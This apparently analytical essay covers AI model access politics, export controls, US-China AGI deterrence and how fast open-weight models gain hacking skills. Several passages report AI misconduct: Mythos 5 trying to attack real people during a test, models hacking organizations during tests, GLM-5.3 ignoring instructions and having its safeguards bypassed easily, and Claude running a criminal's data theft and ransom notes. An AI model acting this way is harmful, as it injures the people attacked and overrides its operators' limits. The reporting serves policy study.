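In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to 12 American technology companies and about 40 other organizations, under a programme called Project Glasswing. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, also got access. AISI published its assessment within about a week of the announcement. It found that Mythos was a significant advance on earlier models but couldn't tell whether Mythos could break into well-defended systems.

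Most other European governments knew little about the model. According to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus*, Politico spoke to officials from eight national cybersecurity agencies, and only Germany's confirmed that it was talking to Anthropic. Even the German agency hadn't tested the model. A spokesman for the Dutch agency, quoted in Antena 3's *Mythos, AI-ul capabil de atacuri cibernetice la scară largă, rămâne inaccesibil*, said that without technical details it was hard to verify how serious the flaws found by Mythos were.

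In late May Anthropic offered access to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The two sides were still arguing about the terms on 12 June, when the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using its newest models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Fable 5 is the same underlying model as Mythos 5, but has stronger safeguards and is meant for the general public. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the order covered even the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone. The law firm HSF Kramer (2026) calls this the first use of export controls to restrict foreign access to frontier models.

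The US imposed the export controls because researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and used it to look for software flaws and write code that exploited them. The decision had little to do with allies. According to ITPro's *Why the US imposed export controls on Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models*, Anthropic replied that most of its models could have found the same flaw. After two weeks, the US government let some trusted American organizations use Mythos 5 again, and Fable 5 returned for everyone about a week later. In exchange, Anthropic added safeguards and promised the government more early access to models that could affect national security.

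Project Glasswing had grown to about 200 organizations by then. *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026) reported that some of them, including Cisco, kept access to Mythos Preview throughout. ENISA lost its promised place and had to wait until September.

| Model and release date | Britain's AISI | The EU's ENISA |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, April | Tested it by mid-April | Got an offer in late May and lost it in June |
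| Claude Mythos 5, June | Was testing it by July | Got it in September |
| GPT-6 Astra, September | Tested it before release | Had it by 10 September |
| Claude Mythos 5.1, September | No access at release | No access at release |

The July date comes from *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), an AISI study of an incident during one of the institute's tests. Business Standard's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026) reports that the European Commission announced ENISA's access to Mythos 5 and confirmed that it didn't extend to Mythos 5.1. According to Sfrijan's *UE obține acces la Mythos 5* (2026), the Commission said ENISA already had access to OpenAI's best models, including GPT-6 Astra. Access therefore depended on the company as well as the country.

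The British worried most about Mythos 5.1, which ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* describes as the first Anthropic model that AISI didn't get to test before release. Some officials suspected that the Trump administration had asked Anthropic to leave AISI out, but nobody had confirmed this, according to Minval Politika's *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели*, which retells a Financial Times report. Anthropic said it was working with the US government to widen access at home and abroad. The British government had already ordered an urgent review of what losing access to the newest models would mean.

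Reports emerged later in September that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from AISI until American officials had reviewed them. In October the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that AISI was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but he didn't promise that this would last. He said in The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* that a country that relies on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

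Even at its best, Britain's arrangement falls well short of parity of access. AISI can find out what a model does and warn the operators of hospitals and power grids, but that doesn't let a British hospital use the model to search its own systems for flaws. American organizations may get that access, because the executive order on AI that President Trump signed in June 2026 allows for giving frontier models to rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities, according to Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026).

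### How Washington sorts countries

The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 exempted 18 allies, including Britain, France, Japan and South Korea, from limits on buying chips. It capped sales to about 120 other countries and barred China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Export*. A buyer in a capped country could import up to 1,700 H100s without a licence, according to the hardware site 3DTested. At the training speed assumed above, 1,700 chips would take almost five years to complete a training run of 10^26 operations. A buyer that stayed below the licensing limit could run good models but had no realistic chance of training a frontier one.

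The rule also covered the weights of closed models trained with at least 10^26 operations. The law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg notes that the rule exempted companies from the United States and some allied countries, and did not cover open-weight models.

In May 2025, after protests from industry and allies, the Trump administration said it wouldn't enforce the rule. It didn't formally repeal most of the rule until November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The repeal removed the control on model weights. Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) counts about 40 countries for which exporters already needed a licence to ship advanced chips. Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates are among them, so Gulf states that want large data centres need American approval. The new rule adds Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand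 and Brazil to that group.

No such list exists for models. Under the June executive order, developers may give the US government up to 30 days with a new model before releasing it to "trusted partners" chosen together with the government. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, points out that a classified threshold determines which models this covers. Just Security adds that the government and a developer might never release a model more widely, leaving the partners with privileged access indefinitely.

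The order says that it creates no mandatory licensing, but the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that after the events of June the system is voluntary in name only. CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) reported in July that the White House had begun choosing which companies got the newest models, though a White House official denied that the White House approves releases. The administration still hadn't published its framework by mid-October, and Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) noted that it was unclear whether developers could share models with foreign governments at all. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* raises the more basic question of whether a company exports anything when its model responds to a foreigner.

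An allied government can therefore look up whether it needs a licence for chips, but not which models it will be allowed to use. In April, Yoshua Bengio complained that companies rather than regulators were deciding how to handle Mythos. By July, one government had taken over much of that decision, but this did little to help other governments.

### Malaysia's terms

The United States doesn't fully trust Malaysia, a partner, with chips. The November rule cites "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion" in Malaysia and the four other added countries, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad*. Exporters don't need a licence for chips meant for an American company, as long as they report the sale. An American cloud provider can therefore equip a data centre in Malaysia with chips more easily than a Malaysian company can. Malaysia may end up hosting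 many chips but controlling few of them.

The rule also requires data centres anywhere to get a licence before renting Chinese companies more computing power than that of about 750 H100s. The four engineers who flew to Malaysia with their hard drives in 2025 had rented about 300 servers, or 2,400 chips at the usual eight per server. If those were H100s, they would be more than three times the limit. Data centres already above the limit have until mid-February 2027 to get a licence. Dechert's *New AI Export Controls* (2026) warns lenders that licensing could delay projects and reduce the value of their collateral.

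Malaysia is also expected to help with enforcement. Its trade minister said in November that data centres would have to disclose their chip imports and electricity use. The US Commerce Department says it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion and may restrict imports from them.

### Sharing and leaking

The best argument for sharing models is that the United States can't run its chip controls alone. It needs the Dutch government to keep ASML's machines out of China and the Malaysian government to watch data centres. The new rule increases this need because it puts duties on data-centre operators outside the United States. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that American regulators had previously said their rules didn't cover renting out computing power. If operators challenge the change, their governments' support will matter, and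 governments that get good models in return have more reason to give it. RAND's coalition scenario assumes this kind of cooperation. CNAS advises the United States to offer other countries AGI that is compatible with democracy, without needlessly limiting their sovereign choices.

The argument against sharing is that each extra site holding a model's weights is another place they can leak from. If each site had an independent 1% chance of a leak in a given year, going from two sites to 12 would raise the yearly chance of at least one leak from about 2% to 11%.

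But an institute can test a model through an account while the weights stay on the developer's servers. Someone who broke into the account could misuse the model or distil it, but only until the developer noticed and closed the account. About 200 organizations were already in Project Glasswing in June, so a dozen allied institutes would have made the group only 6% larger. Accidents are a more serious worry, since Mythos 5 tried to attack real people during AISI's test in July. But Anthropic's models had also hacked three organizations during American tests, so keeping the models in the United States wouldn't have prevented such accidents.

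The risk of leaks is therefore a strong reason not to give allied governments copies of the model, but only a weak reason to deny them accounts. However, allies would need their own copies to stop depending on US permission.

Allies that feel their access is rationed could turn to open or Chinese models, and might then care less about enforcing American chip controls. Britain and the EU didn't turn away in 2026. Both kept negotiating for the American models, though the European Commission complained that security measures shouldn't discriminate against partners. ENISA got a Mythos model five months after Anthropic announced the first one. That wait would have been hard to justify for a more typical model, because open models are about four months behind on average, and a European agency could often download a rough equivalent sooner. Mythos was an exception, because scaling01 doesn't expect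 a Chinese model to match it until about March 2027.

### Signs of parity or dependence

The wait is also the easiest thing to measure, by counting the days between the first American organization's access to each restricted model and the first allied one's. That number can be compared with how far open models lag behind. If the wait shrank to a few days and allied hospitals and utilities got access as well as testing institutes, allies would be close to parity of access. If the wait stayed longer than the open-model lag, they would do better to invest in chips and run open models themselves. Washington's next emergency order will also show whether allies are exempted or again treated like everyone else.

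A government could test how it would cope with losing access to American models by switching them off in a few of its agencies for three weeks, about as long as Fable 5 was unavailable, and having the staff use an open model on domestic chips. It would learn which work stopped, which slowed down, and roughly how many chips it would need to own to get through a longer interruption.

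## What parity would change between rival states

China's best models are six or seven months behind American ones. If the gap closes and both countries have equally good AGI, they might be less likely to fight, because neither could hope to dominate the other. But the risk of war could rise if each lets fast automated systems make decisions that people used to make. That risk also depends a good deal on how they reach parity.

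### On the way to parity

CNAS divides the emergence of AGI into four phases: both countries are pursuing it, one is about to achieve it, only one has it, and both have it.

While rival states are pursuing AGI, each has reason to hurry and to spy on the other, but an attack would risk a war over something that may be years away. The state that is behind may not even want to stop the leader. Karl Mueller suggests in the Perry World House collection that China might be content to let the United States develop AGI first, copy the result, and count on making better use of it.

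The danger grows when one country is close to developing AGI, because its rival then has reason to launch a preventive attack, which weakens an opponent before it becomes too strong. Desperate states have started disastrous wars before, as Japan did in 1941. The leader has reason to hide how close it is or to finish faster, and either would alarm its rival further. Both the United States and China could be tempted to attack if the other were ahead. CNAS wants the United States to run an exercise to test when and how it might intervene to stop China from developing AGI.

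Once one country has AGI, it may want to attack its rival's AI projects to preserve its advantage, while the rival has a strong incentive to steal the technology. If China stayed as far behind the United States as it is now, this phase would last six or seven months.

Once both countries have AGI, neither can stop the other from getting it, so this motive for attack mostly disappears. It could return if one country seemed close to superintelligence, or was turning its AGI into military strength much faster than the other. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, also in the Perry World House collection, expect the major powers to reach each milestone at nearly the same time and to be unsure how long any lead will last, which would give them less reason to gamble. But CNAS warns that the phases may blur together if AGI doesn't arrive at a distinct and visible moment. Two countries could then have parity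 while each believed the other was about to pull ahead.

### Why parity might keep the peace

The best-known argument that matching weapons make rivals safer is about nuclear weapons. In 1981 the American political scientist Kenneth Waltz argued that their gradual spread might make the world more peaceful. Leaders start wars when they expect to gain more than they lose, and with conventional weapons they can persuade themselves that victory will be quick and their losses small. They can't believe this about an enemy who can destroy their cities. To pose that threat, the enemy needs only a few weapons that would survive a surprise attack, so even a small arsenal makes both sides careful. Waltz thought this would hold for harsh or unstable governments too, since their leaders also want to survive.

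His argument doesn't transfer easily to AGI, because the outcome of a war between two armies run by AGI is much harder to predict than the damage a nuclear bomb does to a city. Two countries with the same model could each believe that its own chips, generals or battle plans would bring an easy victory. Rivals with equal AGI might therefore resemble the evenly matched alliances of 1914 more than the nuclear powers of the Cold War.

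Sarah Kreps, a political scientist who contributed to the Perry World House collection, thinks uncertainty of this kind is the main danger. Her argument starts from the security dilemma, in which one state's efforts to protect itself frighten another because outsiders can't tell defence from preparation for an attack. AI makes the dilemma worse because there are no missiles to count and most progress is hidden in code, data and private computers. Kreps therefore thinks the period before AGI is the most dangerous one, and a faster race would shorten it. The United States and the Soviet Union similarly went through repeated crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba between 1945 and 1962.

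She also thinks AGI could calm crises by forecasting their consequences. A government could use it to simulate how a rival would react to a blockade, or how much sanctions would hurt the country that imposed them. Governments and companies could agree on common tests and formats for these simulations without revealing the systems behind them. If the two sides' forecasts agreed even roughly, each would be less likely to misread the other.

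Other contributors give reasons to doubt that the forecasts would be so useful. James Fearon, also a political scientist, points out that there is no real test data for events such as a war between the United States and China, so it would be very hard to tell whether AGI's estimates were better than ours or badly misleading. Mueller expects decisions to go to war to be among the hardest things for AGI to predict. A rival might also plant misleading information, and under parity it would have an equally good system on which to practise the deception.

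Kreps's argument also depends on governments being able to see one another's test results and computing power. She concedes that a state that opens up while its rival stays secretive may lose out. A race gives both states more to hide, so her argument supports openness more than speed.

### Organizations and accidents

Scott Sagan, who debated Waltz in a book first published in 1995, replied that organizations control nuclear weapons and often behave less sensibly than the careful leaders Waltz described. Military officers tend to favour preventive war more than civilians do, and in some countries civilians can't overrule them. Armed forces may also fail to make their weapons able to survive an attack, because this is expensive and goes against their habits.

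Complicated systems also have accidents. During the Cuban missile crisis in 1962, a guard at a base in Minnesota shot at an intruder, probably a bear, climbing the fence. He set off an alarm, and faulty wiring turned it into a signal at a Wisconsin airfield for nuclear-armed fighters to take off. The pilots thought war had begun. An officer drove onto the runway to stop them.

AGI could make that kind of accident harder to stop. In the Perry World House collection, AI policy researcher Miles Brundage describes a "flash war," named after the stock market's "flash crash" of 2010. One side's automated system reacts to a supposed threat, the other side's system reacts to that, and the fighting spreads before any leader understands what is happening. Parity doesn't prevent this, because a flash war requires automated forces on both sides.

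Mueller, by contrast, assumes that wars don't start by accident and says the historical evidence for this is strong. Sagan's cases fit that evidence because they are near misses. But the planes in Wisconsin stayed on the ground because a person had time to stop them. If AGI shortens the time available from minutes to seconds, past crises give much less reason for confidence. Keeping a person formally in charge might not be enough, either. In VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, says commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations unless clear rules specify which decisions people must make.

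### Would AGI undo nuclear deterrence?

Fearon thinks AGI would change relations between nuclear powers less than people expect, even if one side's AGI were better. North Korea has about 7% of the population of the United States and a tiny economy, but its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion. It could destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating the enemy's army. To take away this protection, a country would need AGI that enabled it to destroy all of its opponent's nuclear weapons in a first strike or defend against them almost perfectly.

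A disarming first strike would have to destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stockpiles at almost the same time, and nobody could rehearse it. If it depended on 1,000 independent steps, each with a 99.9% chance of success, the chance that all of them succeeded would be only about 37%. The opponent could lower that chance further with decoys. A perfect missile defence would be even harder to build, and an opponent who feared one could smuggle in a bomb or hide it on the seabed. Russia is already developing Poseidon, a long-range nuclear torpedo that missile defences can't stop.

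This is a strong argument that a disarming strike would probably fail, but it is less reassuring about what frightened governments might do. Fearon accepts that AGI could make existing nuclear forces more vulnerable for a time, and that the resulting arms race could be dangerous. Mueller adds that stability depends on what leaders believe. A government that wrongly thinks its rival will soon be able to disarm it may attack first, so parity does little good unless both sides recognize it.

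### Aggression short of nuclear war

Nuclear weapons don't prevent every war between the countries that have them. India and Pakistan fought over mountain positions near Kargil in Kashmir in 1999, a year after both had tested nuclear weapons. The aggressive adversaries in "The Wild Frontier" would probably take similarly limited risks. They might seize territory that a nuclear rival doesn't consider vital, attack a country without nuclear weapons, or use cyberattacks and sabotage.

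New technology has already helped some countries take territory. Fearon mentions Azerbaijan, which used drones to conquer Nagorno-Karabakh. If China got AGI first, it could use the technology to find and destroy American forces early in an attack on Taiwan. Taiwan is also a flashpoint in RAND's "Cold War 2" scenario.

If both sides had AGI, Fearon guesses that the defender would benefit more. Better surveillance and targeting do the most harm to soldiers crossing open ground, who are usually the attackers. Cyber operations might also discourage aggression, because a commander who can't tell whether the enemy has got into his systems will be less confident that a complicated attack will work.

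These benefits depend on who has AGI where the fighting happens. Parity between the United States and China would help Taiwan if Taiwanese or American forces there used AGI well. It would not help a small country that had neither AGI nor an ally willing to defend it against a neighbour that had downloaded an open-weight AGI model.

### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues expect that no state would dare to bid for dominance, because a rival might sabotage the attempt by secretly spoiling a training run or physically damaging a data centre. They call this restraint mutual assured AI malfunction, after the Cold War idea of mutual assured destruction.

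Deterrence by threat of sabotage requires a rival to have both a strong motive for sabotage and enough information to know when to act. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, gives some reasons to think China would have both. A country with a large enough lead in AI could interfere with its rivals' AI and build a decisive military advantage. If the United States lost control of a superintelligence, that would be just as bad for China. China can also watch American AI development closely.

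Whether sabotage makes sense for a rival can be put roughly as

chance it works × loss it averts > chance the victim traces it × cost of retaliation

Suppose a state is considering sabotaging a rival's AI development. The operation has a 30% chance of averting a loss of 100 units, and the rival has a 50% chance of tracing it and would then inflict a loss of 40. The expected benefit is 30 and the expected cost is 20, so the state attacks. If it stood to lose only 50 units from the rival's progress, the expected benefit would be 15 and it would hold back. Mutual assured AI malfunction can keep the peace only if the benefit of sabotage exceeds the cost when a state bids for dominance and falls below it the rest of the time. Parity helps meet the second condition, because a rival that is merely keeping up poses less of a threat.

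The main objections apply to different parts of this calculation. The RAND researcher who considers the threat not credible doubts that either country could hit enough targets for the attack to work. If Fearon is right that even a country with far better AGI couldn't safely invade a nuclear power, the attack would avert a smaller loss. Mueller points out that covert attacks are hard to deter with threats of retaliation, because the attacker hopes to stay hidden, but attacks small enough to hide may do little damage.

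Hendrycks and colleagues give a reasonable partial answer, which is that a saboteur doesn't have to destroy a country's whole AI industry if spoiling one critical training run would delay its bid for dominance. But the saboteur would need to know which run to spoil. And once a project has produced AGI and copied the weights to many places, destroying a data centre reduces its computing power but doesn't eliminate the AGI. Sabotage therefore seems more useful for delaying the first country to reach AGI than for keeping order once both have it.

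A country could try to make the threat more credible by leaving its own data centres exposed, so that its rival would feel less need to strike early. Mueller thinks this would be difficult for the United States, because its AI industry is large, has many backups, and belongs to several private companies. Leaving data centres exposed also conflicts with the more obvious policy of protecting them.

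### A game between two states

*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) uses game theory to study the same choices. Its first model is a Prisoner's Dilemma in which the United States and China each choose to cooperate or to sabotage the other. Each country does better by sabotaging the other, although both would be better off if neither did.

The payoffs below are invented, but have the order that makes a game a Prisoner's Dilemma. The American payoff comes first in each pair.

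| | China cooperates | China sabotages |
|---|---|---|
| United States cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| United States sabotages | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

The United States does better by sabotaging whatever China does. It gets 4 instead of 3 if China cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if China sabotages. The same is true for China, so both sabotage and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating. Similarly, Root finds that both countries choose sabotage although cooperation would give the highest economic growth.

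Playing the game repeatedly can make cooperation easier, because each side can punish the other later. If they play every year and one betrayal ends cooperation for good, cooperation can last with these payoffs as long as each side values next year's payoff at least a third as much as this year's. But if sabotage could bring a lone winner a "wonder weapon" worth 20, each side would have to value next year's payoff at least about 89% as much as this year's. Root's own results are more pessimistic, because wonder weapons, repeated play and preemptive strikes each make the competition worse. Parity should help to the extent that it makes a lone victory less likely.

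Root then adds dangers that both countries share, such as misuse, AI that escapes control, and the spread of dangerous technology, and finds that these could create conditions for cooperation on nonproliferation. To see why, suppose that for each country that chooses sabotage, both countries lose another 2 units, perhaps because that country neglects security and terrorists steal its models.

| | China cooperates | China sabotages |
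|---|---|---|
| United States cooperates | 3, 3 | −2, 2 |
| United States sabotages | 2, −2 | −3, −3 |

Cooperation is now better whatever the other side does. By cooperating, the United States gets 3 rather than 2 if China also cooperates, and −2 rather than −3 if China doesn't.

This result depends on the danger doubling when both countries are careless. The danger from a leaked model may not double, since one leak can supply everybody. If the shared loss were 2 units whether one country was careless or both were, mutual sabotage would give each country −1. A country that expected sabotage would be better off sabotaging too, because cooperating alone would give it −2. Mutual cooperation would still be stable, but so would mutual sabotage, and each country's choice would depend on what it expected the other to do.

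Expectations also matter in another RAND model, in which countries choose whether to speed up AGI development. The model suggests that they will keep having reason to speed up until they can coordinate based on common knowledge of the risks. Common knowledge here means that both governments are worried, that each knows the other is worried, and that each knows the other is aware of its own worry.

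### The common interest in stopping small groups

The danger from armed nonstate groups is a good candidate for this sort of agreement, because a terrorist with a new virus threatens China as well as the United States. Fearon compares it to the Cold War, when the United States and the Soviet Union realized they both wanted to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. He expects AGI to be much harder to control than nuclear weapons, because wide access would bring enormous scientific benefits and forbidden work would be difficult to detect.

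The United States and China held a round of talks on AI in May 2024, and that November Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans rather than AI should control nuclear weapons. According to *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, direct talks on AI safety then stayed frozen until President Trump visited China in May 2026, when he and Xi agreed to a new dialogue between their governments. The South China Morning Post's *China and US to hold dialogue on AI governance, Beijing confirms* (2026) reported that both countries were worried about terrorists and criminal gangs misusing AI.

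In September the United States and China agreed to set up a direct channel for AI incidents, according to *US, China agree on AI incident channel* (2026). Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. Before the meeting, US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent said the aims of the talks were to prevent misunderstandings, share good ways to test advanced models, keep human judgment in control, and have the two countries alert each other to serious incidents, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*. Afterwards Bessent said the two presidents had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. VOA notes that no written statement from the talks included this.

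An incident channel could be valuable if small groups have AGI. If a criminal gang used a Chinese open-weight model, running on servers in China, to attack the American power grid, American officials might mistake this for an attack by the Chinese government. A direct line would let Chinese officials deny responsibility and help find the gang. But it wouldn't make the attack harder, and none of the aims that Bessent gave would stop a company from publishing the weights of a dangerous model. Shared testing methods might help if governments acted on the results.

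Brundage suggests a more direct measure, a minimum standard of security for perhaps the five to ten most capable AI projects in the world. He thinks both countries could accept it, because each would generally prefer the other to guard its best models well, just as each prefers the other to guard its nuclear weapons. But good security would keep out the other country's spies as well as terrorists. If the United States follows CNAS's advice and prepares to steal AGI from China, it will have a reason to want Chinese security to be poor.

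## Cyberattacks by criminals and other small groups

A criminal gang can shut down a hospital without matching the American government's abilities, but some of the skills for serious hacking have been rare outside governments. States have had skilled teams that could find unknown flaws in well-protected software, write exploits (programs that use a flaw to take control of a computer), and work on one difficult target for months. Most criminals have relied on stolen passwords and on flaws that other people had already found. If anyone could download a model with the skills these criminals lack, small groups could mount attacks that used to require a state.

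### How far behind open models are at hacking

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, compares two Chinese open-weight models, Zhipu's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro, with earlier closed models. AISI gave each model 70 short tasks, such as finding flaws in software, attacking websites and breaking encryption. Eighteen suit people with a technical background but little knowledge of security, eight normally need someone with over ten years' experience, and the rest are in between.

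GLM-5.2 did about as well at every level of difficulty as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which came out four months earlier. V4-Pro was comparable to Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also found GLM-5.2 similar to Opus 4.6 in its own tests, published in *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026).

AISI then had the models attack "The Last Ones", a simulated company network of about 20 computers. A complete attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was also seven months older and hadn't been among the best at hacking.

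AISI therefore puts the lag at four to seven months, based on the short tasks for the lower figure and the long attack for the higher one. It had found a lag of 6–10 months for open models released between January and September 2025. AISI treats the long attack as weaker evidence because it has few simulated networks and can't tell whether a model stopped because it lacked hacking skill or because it couldn't keep a long plan going. But a criminal has to complete a whole attack, so the higher figure may be more relevant.

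The open models were also cheaper. AISI compared costs on tasks that both models in a pair solved every time:

| Open model | Cost per task | Closed model | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | $6.12 | Claude Opus 4.6 | $15.17 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | $0.28 | Claude Opus 4.5 | $12.50 |

One attempt at the simulated network cost about $85 with either Claude model, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. These figures are based on the developers' advertised prices, so a group that ran a model on rented chips would pay a different amount.

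AISI lists several other limits. It made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, so it probably underestimated them slightly. It tested only hacking, so the lag may differ for other dangerous skills. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 were some of the largest advances in hacking that AISI had seen. GLM-5.2 and V4-Pro were catching up with earlier models, so their lag doesn't predict how soon an open model would match Mythos.

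### The test of Kimi K3

UK AISI and CAISI jointly tested Kimi K3 before Moonshot released its weights. In their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the model performed better than GLM-5.2 but much worse than the best American models.

| | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score for writing exploits | 24% | 32% | 76% |
| Full exploits in 41 tasks | 0 | 0 | 20 on average |
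| Average step reached in the 32-step attack | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |

Each of the 41 tasks starts from a known flaw in the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs code from web pages. A full exploit lets the attacker run any program on the victim's computer. Models get partial credit for progress towards one, so K3 could score 32% without completing any. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* gives the 76% figure and reports that GLM-5.2 also produced no full exploits.

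K3 completed the whole network attack in one of its ten attempts, while the two best closed models completed it in six and seven out of ten. Ten attempts are too few to measure K3's success rate well, since one success is consistent with a true rate anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. K3's average of 17 steps also slightly overstates its progress, because the later steps are longer and need more specialized knowledge, as TechInformed points out.

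UK AISI and CAISI found that K3's safeguards didn't stop it from trying to write exploits or attack the network. They switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability, but the public versions have them on, so their comparison with K3 overstates how much better off a criminal would be with an American model. A weaker model that agrees to attack a company may be more useful to a criminal than a stronger one whose public version refuses.

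The Decoder suggests that the same safeguards may explain why K3 did worse at hacking than at most other tasks. If Moonshot trained K3 partly on Claude's answers, as the White House alleges, those answers would have included little advanced hacking, because Anthropic blocks requests for it. This is plausible, but a Chinese laboratory can also train a model to hack without Claude's answers.

### What an undefended network shows

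"The Last Ones" is easier to attack than most real networks. The model starts with access to the network, so it doesn't have to break in. The designers deliberately left a route to the end. There are no defenders or defensive tools, and a model can set off any number of alarms without consequences. K3's success shows that an open model can carry out a long chain of different tasks without human help. It is much weaker evidence of how K3 would do against a company whose staff respond to the attack.

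Suppose each of the 32 steps had a 5% chance of alerting staff, who would then remove the attacker from the network. An attacker that would otherwise always succeed would succeed about 19% of the time. If K3 succeeds 10% of the time on an undefended network, its success rate would fall to about 2%.

Even a 2% success rate could be enough for criminals, who can choose among many targets. At $85 an attempt, attacking 100 such companies would cost $8,500 and succeed against two of them on average. The attackers would first have to get into each network, which might cost more than running the model. Many small organizations have nobody watching their networks at night, or at all, so the undefended test is fairly realistic for them. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that K3 can attack "small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" on its own if somebody directs it and gives it access to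 the network.

### GLM-5.3

Zhipu announced a stronger model, GLM-5.3, in August 2026. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), the company held back the weights for two weeks to improve safeguards because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws.

Anthropic tested GLM-5.3 on the Chrome tasks. Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*, reports that it produced 50 full exploits in 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview. Mythos Preview succeeded in 14% of attempts, while leading American models succeeded in roughly 50% in the British and American test, so the two tests must have differed in their conditions or in the models compared. Measuring GLM-5.3's progress by comparing its 50 exploits with K3's zero would therefore be misleading. The comparison with Mythos Preview is safer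 because Anthropic tested both models, and it suggests that an open model had nearly caught up on this skill in about four months.

Anthropic competes with Zhipu, but others have also found GLM-5.3 unusually capable. The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* reports that CAISI considered it the best open model for hacking so far and put it about four months behind leading American systems. Barry estimates the gap at six to seven months, using a combined index of hacking tests. Irregular, an AI security research company, had GLM-5.3 attempt 13 complicated attacks, and it completed three at least once. GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten in a similar but not identical test.

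GLM-5.3 refused none of Irregular's tasks. In separate tests, it repeatedly copied code from memory after Irregular told it not to, so a score based only on correct answers could overstate its ability. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that simple methods got past the model's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. The same methods failed against Claude models with their safeguards on.

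Better training by Zhipu wouldn't fully solve this problem because, as AISI explains, someone who has downloaded the weights can often reverse the training that makes a model refuse. In *Import AI 465*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark notes that most ideas for governing AI assume governments can act through a small number of companies, and a powerful open model bypasses those companies.

### What open models may do in 2027

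By December 2026 closed models could break into a much better protected network. AISI had spent five months building this network, Zero Energy, which had security software and no route deliberately left open for an attacker. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it finished. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. GPT-6.2 Astra's typical cost was $168.

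This test also had no human defenders, and AISI had again switched off the models' safeguards. A mistake in the setup put the models further inside the network than AISI intended, though they still had no passwords. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) adds that, unlike most organizations' networks, this one was small and had no cloud services.

Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) nevertheless thinks the newest models could perhaps break into some British company networks on their own. He expects open models to have similar abilities during 2027, because AISI finds that they lag the frontier by four to six months. The forecast assumes that open models will keep up after a sudden advance. GLM-5.3's results on the Chrome tasks offer some support for this, but nobody has yet shown an open model solving Zero Energy.

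### Real attacks in 2025

Anthropic published two of the best-known cases, both involving its Claude Code tool. In August 2025 it described a criminal who had stolen data from at least 17 organizations, including healthcare providers, emergency services and government bodies. The criminal directed the operation, while Claude looked for vulnerable systems, helped break into them, collected passwords and decided which data to take. Claude then read the victims' financial records to work out how much to demand, and wrote the ransom notes, some of which demanded more than $500,000. Anthropic didn't say how much the victims paid.

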